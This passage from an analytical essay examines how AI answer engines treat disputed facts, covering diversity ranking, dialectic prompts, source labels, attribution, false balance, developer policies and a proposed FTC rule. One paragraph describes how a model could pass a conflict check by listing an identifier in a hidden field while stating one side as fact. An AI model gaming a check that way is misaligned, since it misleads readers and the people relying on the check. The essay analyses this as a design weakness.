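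The original evidence that people like the results is slight. Carbonell and Goldstein tested the method on five undergraduates, four of whom chose it over ordinary ranking for a search task. Developers can now switch it on in common toolkits, but there seems to be no published test of whether it brings more dissent into answers about disputed facts. A longer list of links doesn't prove that it has worked, since *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that several displayed sources aren't necessarily diverse.

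MMR partly protects against campaigns that copy one text many times, which matters because repetition can sway a model. But it leaves an opening for campaigns that invent a story, because an invented story resembles nothing else and so escapes the similarity penalty. Grouping pages by the answer they give, then taking the best-supported page from each group, would be closer to what a reader needs. However, the engine would have to read many more pages before choosing, so it would take longer to answer.

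### Making the model set out the arguments

A model that receives both accounts may still use only one. Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations*, tried to prevent this with a step-by-step prompt. The model first extracts the main points from five Wikipedia passages, which may be in several languages. It then explains what each passage claims and whether it is relevant, combines the arguments into one explanation "from a neutral perspective", and gives a short answer.

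The researchers tried the method on BorderLines, the dataset of territorial disputes, in English and the languages of two claimants. They scored the answers by whether they named the country in control:

| Model and language | From memory | With passages | With the dialectic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, all three languages | 66.6% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, English | 35% | 50% | 65% |
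| Llama 3 8B, all three languages | 43.3% | 51.6% | 68.3% |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 territories, in which case GPT-4o's rise from 85% to 100% in English would amount to three more answers. The method also raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on ordinary factual questions from 57.4% to 64.8%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, which benefited only after extra training on worked examples.

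The score gives no credit for showing dissent, because naming the country in control is enough for full marks. The explanation before the final answer is the useful part for a contested claim, because the model has to describe what the passages claim. An engine could show readers a shortened version of that explanation, but Ranaldi and colleagues didn't score whether the explanations treated the claimants fairly.

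Liu and colleagues had models check each claim in their answers against every document, then rewrite the answers in light of any conflicts. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 84.9% to 89.0%. Simply telling the model to pay attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%. Where the check found conflicts, the four tested models corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and made 2% to 4% of their right answers wrong.

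In one of the spoiled answers, a model had correctly said that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, but it changed its answer to say that chewing it is illegal because several seemingly authoritative documents said so. Making a model look at conflicting evidence doesn't stop it from siding with the more official-looking majority. The checking is also slow, since ten claims and ten documents require 100 comparisons.

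### Labelling the parties to a dispute

An engine could mark the ministry's page as coming from a party to the dispute, both in the text the model receives and beside the link readers see. The Bayes calculation for the interested ministry depends on that fact. Models respond to labels that name a publisher, but nobody seems to have tested labels that describe the publisher's interest. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues had one model rate the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers, and accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

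The evidence about readers is better. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Nassetta and Gross showed people an election video from the Russian channel RT, with or without YouTube's notice that RT receives government funding. The label reduced the video's influence only when it was too prominent to miss, so a small grey tag beside a citation would probably do little, especially for readers who never look at the citations.

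The label has to go on both the ministry and the villagers' association, or the engine will discount only one of them. It also has to apply to a particular claim, because a ministry is a party to the question of why the families left, but perhaps not to how much water the reservoir holds. Labels for whole organisations also cause disputes. In 2023 Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated media", a term it had used for outlets such as RT, and NPR stopped posting there.

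People would also try to avoid the label or to attach it to others. A government could pay for a website that looks independent, and the site would support the government's account without carrying the label unless the engine checked the registers of foreign agents. A company could sue a newspaper over its report on a chemical spill, which would make an independent source a party to the dispute.

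### Saying who makes each claim

Attribution needs no new technology. An engine could replace "Four people died" with "The ministry counts four dead and the villagers' association counts thirty; no outside investigator has reached the site." This takes 18 words instead of three. The AI Overviews that Huang and colleagues collected averaged 83 words, enough for about four such sentences.

Asking models to attribute information and point out conflicts seems to have little effect on their scores. In the report-writing test by Liu and colleagues, detailed instructions to do so lowered GPT-5.4 mini's share of conflicted claims from 51.3% to 50.2%, while Qwen3 32B's share rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. The researchers suspect that these results are partly due to their measure, which may split "A reports X; B reports Y" into two claims and count each as taking a side, even though a reader would find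 the sentence balanced.

A program can enforce the rule more strictly than a prompt can. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) describes a system that sorts the evidence before the model writes. Where the evidence remains unresolved, the model must say so, give the competing values, and list an identifier for the conflict. A separate check rejects any answer that picks a side without listing that identifier. The check looks only for the identifier, so a model could pass by listing it in a field that readers never see while stating one side's figure as fact in the text.

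Attribution can also mislead even without loaded verbs such as "allege". It can make a well-established fact look like one party's opinion, and a cautious opening can hide a clear conclusion. *Althea* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the Obamas had sold a house to someone named Wexner. Perplexity began by calling the claim "mostly true with some clarification" and said only in its last sentence that the Obamas had not sold the house, so someone who read only the first line would have believed the claim.

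### The danger of false balance

Newspapers have already tried a general rule of giving both sides. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that its causes were natural. Scientific assessments grew steadily more confident of the human contribution over those years, so the balanced articles gave readers a false picture of the science. A follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff found that the problem had largely disappeared from the American papers by 2005, which suggests that journalists can learn when not to give both sides equal attention.

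Companies have exploited the norm of including opposing views. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". The industry needed only to keep the link between smoking and disease looking unsettled. An answer engine that had to include an opposing view would be easier to manipulate than a newsroom, since a single well-written page might be enough.

A note about the balance of opinion may not fully offset the effect of quoting both sides. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler reported in 2016, people saw how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side thought the experts agreed less than people who saw only the numbers did. An engine that quotes one historian for a claim and one against, and adds that most historians agree with the first, may still leave readers thinking that the profession is divided.

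Readers don't seem to mind two-sided answers much when the dispute is about values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues such as gun control and immigration. The balanced answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. People on the more conservative side of an issue gave these answers an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave answers that argued their own side 0.74. On the more liberal side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.75. The gap was much larger on some issues, including 26% for opponents of legal abortion. Some people also complained of false balance.

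Approval is a poor guide on questions of fact. Stray and colleagues chose policy questions, and they only hypothesise that their approach would also encourage accuracy. People who believe a government's false denial might well approve of an answer that treats the matter as unsettled.

### When dissent belongs in an answer

An engine needs a rule that depends on the evidence as well as on the existence of a disagreement. It could apply the same test to every account, official or not:

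1. Does the account address the question that the reader asked?
2. Do identifiable people hold it, and do they have first-hand knowledge, evidence that others can check, or enough influence that readers will probably meet their account anyway?
3. Has stronger evidence already answered it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the engine should leave the account out. Otherwise, if stronger evidence has not rebutted the account, the engine should present it beside its rivals and attribute each one. If stronger evidence has rebutted it, the engine should state the finding as fact, then summarise the dissenting account in a sentence and explain why it fails.

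The history of the "comfort women" includes both a settled question and an open one. The settled question is whether Japan's military helped to run the wartime brothels. Some Japanese nationalists say that private brokers ran them independently. Their account is relevant and has well-known supporters, but the army documents that Yoshimi published in 1992 refute it. An engine should therefore begin with "yes", describe the documents, and give the denial at most one sentence. Japan's government accepts that the military was involved, so the dissenters are rejecting an official account. A rule of always adding views that disagree with official sources would make this answer worse.

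No complete records survive of how many comfort women there were, so historians estimate the number of soldiers, divide it by the number of soldiers for each woman, and multiply by a figure for turnover. Yoshimi started from three million soldiers and got a range from 45,000 women, assuming one for every 100 soldiers and a turnover of 1.5, to 200,000, assuming one for every 30 and a turnover of 2. The historian Hata Ikuhiko used different assumptions and arrived at about 20,000. Nobody has evidence that settles the ratio or the turnover, so a good answer would give the range, name the historians and explain why their figures differ. A website that gave a number without a method would fail the second question.

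The third question gives a great deal of power to whoever judges the evidence. An engine that treated Judge McEachern's findings as final would have rejected the Gitxsan histories. Requiring it to explain why would have reduced the damage, because readers could have judged his reasons themselves.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule. Under its 2025 editions, models were supposed to explain the strongest arguments for each significant position and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The rule doesn't specify which should count for more when acceptance and evidence conflict. For example, a government's account may be widely accepted mainly because the government has published so much about it.

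Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and to use neutral wording instead of loaded terms. It also warns against false balance and asks Claude to be plain where the evidence is clear. Deciding which questions are genuinely contested is difficult, because a government that denies something well documented will insist that the matter is contested.

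In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposite political positions, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides alike in 94% of the pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers. A model can produce both results by arguing equally well for whichever side each user requests, without presenting the other side. DeepTRACE would count such one-sided answers as failures.

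Stray and colleagues criticise the developers' tests for considering only the American left and right, for not asking people to rate the answers, and for defining terms such as "balance" loosely. They also call the tests proprietary, which seems unfair to Anthropic, since it released its prompts and grading instructions. The narrow political focus is the bigger problem for contested claims about land and history. A dispute between a ministry and displaced villagers may not divide into left and right, so an engine could score highly on these tests and still always give the ministry's death toll.

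### The US proposal on ideological distortion

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. It said that companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers (FTC, 2026). It cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state pressing companies to alter outputs, and argued that federal rules override such a law where they conflict. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

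The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company may avoid deception by truthfully disclosing its model's aims. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reads this as requiring repeated, clear and conspicuous notices that a system puts certain objectives ahead of what users expect. A company might need such a notice if it designed its answer engine to include a dissenting page in place of a more relevant one. It might also need one if it deliberately favoured government pages and the FTC regarded that as ideological.

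There is a reasonable case for some oversight. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for information. Readers can't see a hidden instruction to favour one party, and competition won't correct a bias that customers can't detect.

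But the FTC must decide what is accurate before it can find that a company has suppressed accuracy. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Fentonmiller (2026) added in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and neglects Supreme Court rulings on free speech. The National Consumer Law Center complained in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC treats attempts to correct discrimination as ideological bias, which, if true, means the proposal already favours one definition of neutrality.

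The threat of an inquiry could influence answers even if the FTC never won a case. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) warns that any perceived bias could prompt one, and that businesses building on other companies' models also face this risk. If the US military and a human-rights group gave different death tolls for an American airstrike, a company worried about an inquiry would have a reason to put the military's figure first, because the agency judging the answer's accuracy would belong to the same government as the military.

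A narrower rule could avoid most of this by requiring companies to publish how their engines choose, rank and label sources, and to let outsiders test whether the description is true. The FTC could penalise a company for misdescribing its method without ruling on how many people the airstrike killed.
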